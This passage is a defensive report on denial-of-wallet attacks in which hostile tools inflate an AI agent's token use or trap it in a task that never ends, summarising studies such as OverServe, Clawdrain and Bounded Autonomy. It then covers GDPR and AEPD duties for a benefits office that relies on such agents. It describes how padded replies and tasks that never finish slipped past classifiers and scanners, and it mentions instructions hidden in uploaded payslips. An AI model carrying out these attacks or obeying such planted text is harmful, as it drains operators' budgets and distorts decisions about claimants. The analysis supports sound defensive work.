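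The attack also slowed other work on the same machine. Ordinary tasks ran at about half their usual speed on average. At peak, the long conversations filled 35% to 74% of the memory set aside for them, compared with less than 1% normally. A tool that wastes one agent's budget could therefore also delay other customers who share the provider's machines.

### Why checking the answer misses the attack

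A program that checks only the final answer will miss this attack, because the answer is right and the waste happened earlier. Zhou and colleagues found that checking the whole record didn't help much either. They asked the model itself whether to abort, and gave the full record to two programs that classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Each of these flagged the refined attack less than 3% of the time, although they often flagged Overthink.

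The safety programs missed the attack because they look for harmful content, and a long exchange with a tool contains none. The model had little reason to refuse the extra calls, since they looked like part of the procedure. A filter for unusual wording also failed, because the tool's text was no more unusual than ordinary documentation.

The amount of work does stand out. An operator who knows that a question normally takes about 100 output tokens could raise an alarm at 5,000 without understanding the conversation. This requires a record of normal use for each kind of task, which new or unusual tasks don't have.

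### Why each extra call costs more than the last

Each time an agent's program sends the conversation back to the model, the provider charges for all of it, so it can charge many times for the same tool output. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a search through a three-page document. In one run, the tool added 400 useless tokens only to its first reply, and each of the next three calls to the model was about 400 tokens longer than normal. In another, the tool padded every reply, and the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens.

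If the first call contains P tokens and each exchange with a tool adds T more, the input over N calls comes to

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

The last part grows with roughly the square of the number of calls. Suppose the benefits office's agent starts each claim with 2,000 tokens of instructions and documents, and each exchange adds 500. A simple claim takes four calls to the model:

4 × 2,000 + 500 × 6 = 11,000 tokens

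A hostile tool can increase the number of calls, the length of each exchange, or both:

| Calls to the model | Tokens added per exchange | Total input tokens | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 11,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 38,000 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 500 | 470,000 | 43 |
| 40 | 5,000 | 3,980,000 | 362 |

At €2 per million input tokens, the normal claim costs about two cents and the worst one about €8. If the tool did this to all 500 claims in a day, the office would pay nearly €4,000 instead of €11. Many providers discount text they have processed recently, which would reduce both bills.

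The office can slow this growth by shortening old replies. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks that required information from earlier steps, using models from two providers. The agents completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other when ordinary code replaced old replies with brief summaries of the facts, but two with each when the code deleted old replies. On another set of tasks, keeping the full history cost 21% to 30% more than summarising it.

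### Smaller increases in a working agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, using three pay-per-use models. They delivered the attack through a skill that came with a small program. The input grew to between 2.7 and 16.4 times its usual size, depending on the model and the intensity of the attack. The cost at list prices rose by similar factors.

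These increases are far below 658, partly because a working agent already reads a lot. OpenClaw's ordinary requests used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, since the program sends its instructions and skill descriptions with every call. The models also took shortcuts, such as writing a script to generate long text instead of writing the text themselves. At the highest intensity, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only 1,273 tokens, but its input rose from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens as it reread the growing history. The cost of the request rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents.

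The attacked agent didn't always return the expected result. At the same intensity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to do so and cost about $1.01 instead of $0.19. Operators estimating the cost of such an attack should probably start from these figures, although they cover only one agent program. Neither study observed an attack on a real customer, and Zhang and colleagues did not estimate how common such attacks are.

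### A truthful tool and a task that never ends

The tools in these two studies mislead the agent about the work it needs to do. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool can exhaust an agent while returning only true information. The victim in its scenario is a company that sells business software by subscription and pays the model's usage fees itself. The attacker is a customer who can give the agent tasks and propose new tools for it.

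In one test, the agent had to create a chat channel for a team and post a message. The request also asked it to confirm, before stopping, that the staff directory had finished updating. The attacker's tool reported the directory's status accurately, but people kept changing the directory, so the update never finished. The agent created the channel, posted the message and kept checking. It made 40 tool calls instead of the usual five, stopping only when it reached its limit of 40 turns. With a limit of 200, it made 200 calls in all three repetitions.

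The researchers varied the conditions to find out what kept the agent going:

| Condition | Tool calls (median) | Reached the 40-turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, with the status tool available | 4 | No |
| Request to confirm, with no changes to the directory | 5 | No |
| Ten changes, then no more | 37 | No |
| Continual changes | 40 | Yes |
| Continual changes, but the tool checks only the version it saw first | 22 | No |

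The status tool had no effect by itself, and the agent never used it when given the original request. The attack needed the tool, the altered request and constantly changing data together, so a reviewer would have to run all three together to catch it. Five scanning programs examined 22 of the attack tools and flagged none. Of four research detectors, the one that flagged the most tools flagged six.

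The last row of the table suggests giving the agent a fixed target as a remedy. This would help even without an attacker. A developer at the benefits office might tell the agent to make sure the income register is up to date before deciding a claim. Employers report wages all day, so the agent could keep checking for hours. It should instead check whether the register includes everything employers had reported by the date of the claim.

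Yu and colleagues selected the tasks and looked for the most effective combinations, so their results show what is possible rather than what is typical. They also simulated the changes to the directory. Models differed a good deal, but choosing a different model is not a dependable defence. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped by itself after 26 calls in one version of the chat-channel test, yet on a different set of tasks it made 94 times its normal number of requests, the largest increase in the study.

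### Bounded Autonomy

A more dependable defence takes the decisions about stopping and spending away from the model. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, do this with ordinary code that sits between the agent and everything it calls:

1. Before the work starts, the code divides the task into fixed steps. Each step gets one token budget, based on what such work normally needs.
2. Before each call to the model, the code sets aside the most that the call could cost. If the budget can't cover it, the call doesn't go out.
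3. The code checks the organisation's own records to see whether a step is complete. A claim by the agent or by a tool doesn't count.
4. When a step is complete, a short summary replaces the conversation so far.
5. If a step runs out of budget or stops making progress, the agent may resume from the last verified point. All such attempts share a reserve of 10% of the total budget, and a task gets no more than three.

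Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks, mostly for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of steps but none of the protections. These are the results with one of the two models, Qwen3.8-Flash, at the highest intensity of each attack:

| Situation | Tokens per task without the defence | Tokens with it | Change in success rate |
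|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 179,400 | 179,800 | None (76%) |
| Useless text added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One enormous tool reply | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The defence cut token use by 77% when a tool returned an enormous reply, but by only 5% when it returned false errors. When the tool repeatedly added useless text, the defence also saved tokens, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%.

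Normal work hardly suffered overall. With the other model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the success rate rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. That rise is only about four tasks out of 127, so it isn't good evidence of an improvement. Results did get worse on some kinds of task. With Qwen, telephone-company tasks used 9% more tokens, and the success rate on shopping tasks fell by five percentage points.

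The larger drawback is the preparation required. Someone has to define the steps in advance, write a check for each, and collect examples of normal work for every combination of model and task type. The benefits office could do this because its claims follow a set procedure and its decisions leave records. A company that uses an agent for open-ended research would find it much harder. Both agents in the experiment had the list of steps, so the results also don't show whether a fixed list makes an agent less capable.

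The tests did not include the attacks in *Beyond Max Tokens* or OverServe. Checking the organisation's records should help against OverServe, since the code could close the task as soon as the channel and message existed. But if a developer had listed the directory update as a step, the agent would still use up that step's budget.

### Limits on steps, time and spending

Most operators will start more simply, with a fixed limit on what an agent may use. A limit on the number of calls doesn't stop one enormous reply, and a limit on tokens doesn't stop a tool that takes ten minutes to answer. A time limit lets a fast loop run up a large bill. Operators therefore need several limits together. Chen and colleagues allowed each task 100 calls to the model, 400 calls to tools and 35 minutes, with two minutes for any one tool call.

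Fixed limits contain an attack but don't detect it. When Zhou and colleagues limited tokens and tool calls, their attack still worked on most models and used as much of the allowance as it could. In OverServe, raising the limit from 40 turns to 200 made the attack five times as long.

A strict limit also stops legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that allowed at most five turns of tool use in a row. It interrupted all 60 of their legitimate long tasks, which needed eight to twelve steps. They replaced it with a rule that applied only when the conversation was growing unusually fast, which interrupted none of them. Their full set of checks still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, they designed the new rule using those same 60 tasks, so it might do worse on others.

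Limits on spending had a similar effect. A fixed limit of $0.10 cut off 9 of 24 legitimate tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of the task's ten stages, so the operator paid for nearly all the work and got no result. Under another rule, the agent could spend up to $0.16 if ordinary code confirmed that it was making progress. It completed 22 tasks, compared with 13 under the fixed limit. But it had more money to spend, so the comparison can't show whether checking its progress helped.

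At the benefits office, a strict spending limit would mostly affect people with complicated lives. Suppose the office allows ten cents per claim, more than four times the normal cost. At €2 per million input tokens, that pays for 50,000 tokens, or 11 calls of the usual size. A claimant with three jobs and a recent change of address might need 14 calls, which take 73,500 tokens, so the agent would stop before finishing the claim. If the program cut each old exchange from 500 tokens to 100, the same 14 calls would take 42,300 tokens, which is within the limit.

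When a claim reaches the limit, the office should also send it to an employee with everything the agent has found so far, rather than refuse it. Staff can review ten extra claims a day, which is just enough if 2% of the 500 daily claims reach the limit. If 5% do, staff receive 25 a day and the backlog grows by 15.

Bounded Autonomy's reserve gives interrupted work another chance, as those employees do. Without the reserve, the agent still stayed within its budget but completed only 21% to 31% of tasks under the three attacks, which would have left most customers without help. With the reserve, it completed 55% to 64%.

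A single daily limit for the whole office would be easier to set, but a few claims could use up the whole budget. At €8 each, seven claims would exceed a limit of €50, and the agent would stop work on all the others. With a limit of ten cents per claim, 500 claims can't cost more than €50, and a claim that reaches its limit doesn't stop work on the others.

Attackers can exploit even a limit per claim. If a hostile tool pushes every claim over the limit, the office saves its money, but the agent decides no claims and the staff must handle all 500. The office's program should therefore track how often claims reach the limit. If 2% of claims normally reach it, the chance that three particular claims in a row will do so is 0.02³, or one in 125,000. After three in a row, the program could pause new claims and alert an employee, who can look for the tool causing the extra calls.

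The office can't expect the tool's developer to provide these limits. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of 95 public MCP projects and found a working safeguard of this kind in 17, only one of which limited cost. They reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software kit, who replied that the application running the agent is responsible for controlling how tool results return to the model.

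## Spain's 2026 guidance on AI agents and the duties it rests on

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, an organisation that deploys an AI agent is responsible if an outside service misleads the agent into wrongly refusing a claim. On 18 February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published a 71-page guide on how the GDPR applies to AI agents, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026).

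The AEPD calls its guidance an introductory study. It is not law, and PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* (2026) notes that it isn't an enforcement ruling either. A court could interpret the GDPR differently, and authorities in other countries don't have to follow the AEPD's interpretation. But the AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain, so an organisation there would need a good reason to ignore its advice.

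The AEPD suggests that organisations start by imagining people doing the agent's task. If an employee or a travel agency could lawfully use certain data to book a trip, the same analysis applies to an agent that books it, along with an assessment of any risks the technology adds. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* likewise concludes that an agent's autonomy doesn't shift legal responsibility away from the organisation deploying it.

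### Two places for outside services

The AEPD discusses outside services under two headings. Under authorised processing, it describes a weakness that can cause problems without an attack. A provider changes its data format, lets the quality of its service drop or discontinues the service, and the organisation has no alternative. Under unauthorised processing, it lists suspensions, impersonation and denial-of-service attacks. These can stop an agent from working or lead it to give wrong answers that affect decisions about people.

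Suspension doesn't fit neatly under the second heading, since nobody gained unlawful access to data in the Microsoft outage or the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The agent gets no reply in either case, so it can't distinguish a suspension from an attack. The distinction matters more to the staff who respond, because someone may have obtained personal data in an attack but not in a shutdown.

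The English version of the guidance also obscures a legal point by describing a paralysed agent as creating an "availability gap". The term in the AEPD's Spanish original, "brecha de disponibilidad", means an availability breach, a kind of personal data breach that an organisation may have to report.

The AEPD also describes an agent that receives incomplete data, treats it as complete and then carries out the wrong tasks. Kaynar and colleagues measured this failure nine months later, and their agents handled it worse than any other failure tested.

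### What the AEPD recommends

The AEPD advises organisations to assume that failures will happen. As evidence, it reports that organisations in Spain sent people more than 200 million data breach notices in 2025, an average of four per inhabitant. A system should therefore "fail safe", meaning it should do as little harm as possible to people when something goes wrong. At the benefits office, that means holding a claim instead of refusing it when the income register is down.

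Several of the AEPD's measures reduce an agent's exposure to outside services. One is a catalogue of approved services, which records each service's version, reliability and suitable uses. The catalogue also stops an agent from calling a service that the model has made up. The organisation should then allow only the services that each task needs. An agent that looks up housing rules doesn't need web search if the office keeps its own up-to-date collection of them. Leaving out web search removes one service that could fail or be faked, although somebody has to maintain the collection.

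The AEPD's advice on what a tool sends back is much less detailed. It recommends "guardrails" on tool responses but doesn't specify what they should check. The experiments with partial data suggest that operators most need detail here. The benefits office would have to choose its own checks, such as the checks on counts, dates and distributions that could have helped Equifax's customers.

Golden testing could fill part of this gap. The organisation keeps a set of cases with known correct results and reruns them whenever a service changes. Suppose the tax authority agreed to keep a record in its register of an invented person with two jobs, paying €900 and €700. The office's program could request that record every hour and stop the agent if the total was not €1,600. Within an hour, this would detect a fault that shortens every reply, but it could miss one that affects only some records.

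The AEPD suggests requiring human approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. It also advises organisations to consider ways of reversing what an agent has done. The office could keep approvals reversible until the end of the day by sending all payments in one batch then, though claimants would wait a few hours longer for their money. If staff discovered a fault at noon, they could withdraw that morning's approvals before any money moved.

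The AEPD also recommends circuit breakers, alerts for when an agent repeatedly fails to reach a tool, and contingency plans that state who does what and with which resources. These plans should cover evenings and weekends, since the June order reached Anthropic on a Friday evening.

The guidance has no separate entry for backup providers, though it names the lack of an alternative as a weakness. It also gives no thresholds or order of priority. The AEPD warns against piling up measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre", but leaves each organisation to find that evidence.

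### The Rule of 2

One test in the guidance is unusually concrete. The AEPD recommends the "Rule of 2" as a starting point. The rule comes from browser security, and other authors, Meta among them, had already reworked it for AI agents. An agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision:

1. Process information from sources that the organisation does not control.
2. Access sensitive information.
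3. Take actions automatically.

The benefits office's agent does all three if it reads claimants' uploaded documents, looks up their incomes and records decisions. An uploaded payslip might contain hidden instructions to the model, so the office should have a person approve the agent's actions or keep uploaded documents away from it.

Without the uploads, the agent might pass the test, because its information would come only from the identity firm and the tax authority. But if an impostor replaced the register, the agent would be reading uncontrolled information again and would no longer pass, even though nobody at the office had changed anything. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity, and the rule doesn't cover whether data are complete or up to date.

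### The duties in the GDPR

The AEPD's recommendations rest on a handful of articles that bind the office whether or not it follows the guidance.

| GDPR article | Duty | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date | Use a complete income figure for the right month |
| 22 | Do not leave decisions with serious effects to automation alone, with some exceptions | Have a legal basis for automatic refusals, or let a person decide |
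| 25 | Build data protection into the system from the start | Settle what happens without the register before the first claim |
| 28 | Have a binding contract with each processor | Sign contracts with the AI company and the identity firm |
| 32 | Keep systems secure, available and resilient, and restore access in good time | Rehearse the switch to a fallback |
| 33 | Report breaches to the data protection authority unless a risk to people is unlikely | Report within 72 hours where feasible |
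| 34 | Tell the people affected when a breach is likely to put them at high risk | Write to claimants |

Most of these duties depend on circumstances. Article 5 requires every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data, but it doesn't require the data to be perfect. The duties in Articles 25 and 32 depend partly on cost and risk. An office whose decisions determine whether people can pay their rent therefore has to do more than one that sends out newsletters.

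Article 22 covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree, such as a refusal of housing benefit. A public office can still fully automate such decisions if a law authorises it and protects the people concerned. The other exceptions, for contracts and explicit consent, rarely suit public benefits.

If no such law exists, a person has to make a real decision. According to the AEPD, that person needs, among other things, the authority to change the result, relevant training, independence, and enough information and time. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour and the office's staff can do 30 a day. If they had to approve all 500 daily decisions, they would have less than two minutes for each, hardly enough for a real decision. Even with more time, a careful reviewer would probably confirm the agent's mistake if the file showed only one of the claimant's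 two jobs.

### Where the contract stops

Under Article 28, a processor must follow the controller's instructions, protect the data and get permission before bringing in another processor. It must also help the controller meet its duties on security and breaches. The AEPD points out that online providers often change their terms unilaterally or alter the product without notice. It recommends checking contracts repeatedly, perhaps with an agent that compares the old and new terms. Finding a bad change is useful only if the office can reject it or stop using the service, and a small office has little power over a large AI company.

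The tax authority is a controller in its own right, so no Article 28 contract covers the income register. The AEPD treats a request to such a register as a transfer of data between two controllers. The office can't instruct or audit the tax authority as it could a processor.

This also leaves a gap in who has to warn whom. A processor must inform its controller of a breach, but the GDPR has no equivalent rule between independent controllers. Article 19 requires a controller that corrects personal data to tell the organisations it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But if the register holds the right data and only its reply was too short, the tax authority has no stored record to correct. It could fix its software, and neither rule would clearly require it to warn the benefits office. Equifax did not begin telling lenders about its wrong scores until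 about six weeks after fixing the problem.

The office can try to close the gap with a separate agreement. It could ask the tax authority for notice before the format changes, a warning about faulty replies, and the number of jobs each reply should contain. If the tax authority refuses, the office has to rely on its own checks.

### When an outage counts as a data breach

A data breach can occur without any data being stolen. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, distinguish three types. A confidentiality breach exposes data to the wrong people, an integrity breach alters data, and an availability breach destroys data or cuts off access to them. One incident can involve all three.

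Even a temporary loss of access can be a breach, although planned maintenance is not. The controller has to document every breach, but it reports a breach to the authority only if a risk to people is not unlikely. The EDPB gives these examples:

| Loss of access | Tell the authority? | Tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|
| A power cut stops a call centre for several minutes | No | No |
| A media company can't send newsletters for several hours | Probably not | Probably not |
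| Ransomware locks data that have no backup | Yes, if people are likely to suffer consequences | Depends on the data and the consequences |
| A cyberattack makes hospital records unavailable for 30 hours | Yes | Yes |

The harm to people matters more than the length of the outage. A newsletter service can be down for a few hours without hurting anyone, but a much shorter outage might force a hospital to cancel an operation.

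The 72 hours start when the controller becomes "aware" of the breach, which the EDPB defines as being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly. It can send an initial report and add details later, but it must explain any delay beyond 72 hours. A controller that fails to report can be fined up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, although each country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies.

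A controller normally becomes aware of a breach at its processor when the processor reports it. The processor must report without undue delay and should not wait until it has assessed the risk. If the incident affects many customers, the EDPB expects the processor to give each of them details. The controller must also record the cause of the breach. Anthropic's customers could not have found the cause of the mid-August 2026 model failures in the company's public notices.

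These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the wider package, which is not yet law.

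### If the income register is down

Suppose the register stops responding at 9 am on a Tuesday and the office pays benefits on Friday afternoon. The agent should pause claims that need the register, and the office should record when the fault began, its cause if known, and which claims it affects. Staff can handle urgent cases using payslips. If the agent treated missing income data as zero, the office would also violate the accuracy principle, even if the register were down only for planned maintenance.

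It is unclear whether the office has suffered a breach of its own. The tax authority has lost access to data it controls, so it must make its own assessment. The EDPB's examples of lost access involve an organisation's own systems, whereas the office never held the current income figures. The AEPD's Spanish text supports a wider reading, because it uses the term "availability breach" for cases where an agent stops because an outside service has failed. Recording the outage as a breach would do the office little harm.

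If the register returns by Tuesday afternoon, the record is probably enough. If it is still down on Thursday and hundreds of people may miss their rent money, the office should report the breach to the data protection authority. Assuming the office was aware of the breach by 10 am on Tuesday, its 72 hours to report end by 10 am on Friday, before anyone has missed a payment. It therefore has to judge the risk without waiting for complaints.

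The office should also tell the claimants who may not be paid, because losing a home is a serious risk. A useful message would explain how to send in a payslip or ask for a provisional payment, not just state that "systems are experiencing difficulties".

### If the register returns half a record

A shortened reply can harm claimants by leading the agent to grant or refuse the benefit wrongly. The claimant whose second job is missing from the reply receives the benefit without being entitled to it. Another claimant lost a job that paid €1,600, but the reply leaves out the entry showing that the job ended, so the agent refuses the claim even though this person has no income.

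Once the office discovers the fault, it should stop all decisions that depend on the register, including approvals, and tell the tax authority at once. The tax authority may not know of the fault, and other public bodies may be using the same replies. The office can then use its saved replies to find the affected decisions and redo them with the complete records. It should tell every claimant whose result changes what went wrong and how to challenge the new decision.

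It is less clear whether the office also has to report to the data protection authority. The EDPB describes personal data as damaged when they are altered, corrupted or no longer complete, and the GDPR's definition of a breach covers data in transmission. Both points suggest an integrity breach. But the definition also requires a breach of security, and an ordinary programming error arguably only produced inaccurate data. If people have lost money, reporting is the safer choice, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time, while failing to make a required one may lead to a penalty. The office has to correct the decisions whether or not the error counts as a breach.

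The office also needs to find out where the other half of the record was lost. If the tax authority's software dropped it, the tax authority must repair the fault. If the MCP server that connects the agent to the register cut the reply short, and a company hosts that server, the company is normally a processor and Article 28 applies. But if the office runs the server on its own machines, the developer who wrote it may never handle any personal data. In that case the developer is not a processor, and the office is responsible under the GDPR for having installed the program.

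### If someone impersonates the register

If an impostor answers the office's requests for three working days, at 500 claims a day, it receives the names and identity numbers of 1,500 people. That is a confidentiality breach even if the impostor passed on the real register's answers and every decision was correct. It may also have returned false incomes, which would be an integrity breach as well.

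The office should take these steps:

1. Disconnect the false service, put claims on hold and preserve the logs.
2. Replace any passwords or access keys that the impostor may have seen.
3. Warn the tax authority, since the impostor may be deceiving other offices too.
4. Report to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming reasonably certain, with the approximate number of people and the likely consequences.
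5. Tell the 1,500 people if the risk to them is high, which it probably is if a criminal could use the details for identity fraud.
6. Decide the claims again with data from the genuine register.

The office should not wait to finish the last step before reporting. It may know within an hour that the data went to a stranger but need weeks to find every wrong decision. The EDPB allows reports in stages for this reason. It also reminds controllers that other laws may require a separate report, for example to a cybersecurity authority.

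The agent can't do much of this work. The model receives only the text of each reply, so a normal-looking reply from an impostor gives it no sign that anything is wrong. The program around the agent has to record which server answered each request. The office should not trust the agent's account of what happened until staff have compared it with the logs.

### Backup providers and data sharing

A backup makes it easier to satisfy Article 32, but it can conflict with data minimisation, which limits processing to the data an organisation needs. The AEPD lists more parties, more recipients and more stored copies among the issues agents can raise. The office has to tell claimants who receives their data, and it needs further safeguards if a provider processes the data outside the EU.

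The office can avoid much of the conflict by sending the backup provider no personal data until it needs the backup. Before then, it can sign the contract, name the provider in its privacy notice and test the model with invented claims. If it had to use the backup for 12 working days, about as long as the withdrawal of Fable 5, it would send that provider 6,000 claims. That is less than 5% of the roughly 125,000 the backup would receive each year if every claim went to both providers. However, switching would take longer, and tests with invented claims might miss problems that real ones would reveal.

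A second AI company can't replace the income register. The office could keep a copy of the register's data, but a full copy would expose the incomes of people who have never applied for a benefit. Keeping only the latest figure for current claimants limits the exposure and may be enough to continue existing payments, but it would not help new applicants or show that someone had just lost a job. The office could ask those people for payslips, which involves no new company but takes staff time.

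Minimisation can also make errors harder to detect. In the AEPD's example, asking the organiser whether one employee is on a guest list reveals less than downloading the whole list. The benefits office could likewise ask the register only whether a claimant earns less than €1,500. But if the register had left out a second job, a "yes" would hide the omission. The office would do better to request the total income, the month and the number of jobs, without the employers' names. It could then compare the number of jobs with the claimant's application while collecting much less than the full record.

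### The AI Act and the rules for banks

The EU's AI Act addresses faults in outside services more directly than the GDPR does. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with other systems. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, so the benefits office's agent would probably count as high-risk.

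The rule does not apply yet. The EU postponed it through an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, both give 2 December 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems. Article 15 mainly binds the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. An office that builds its own agent could therefore have to meet it directly. "As resilient as possible" doesn't set a minimum availability, so technical standards and later decisions will have to define it more precisely.

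Banks, insurers and other financial firms already have stricter rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to consider the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier. For services that support critical functions, they also need a plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting their business. A bank whose agent assesses loans with a hosted language model would probably need one.

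DORA also lets European financial supervisors directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. Article 28 of the GDPR leaves that oversight largely to each customer, through its contract with the supplier. The benefits office is not a financial firm, so it has to write its own exit plan and persuade its suppliers to cooperate.
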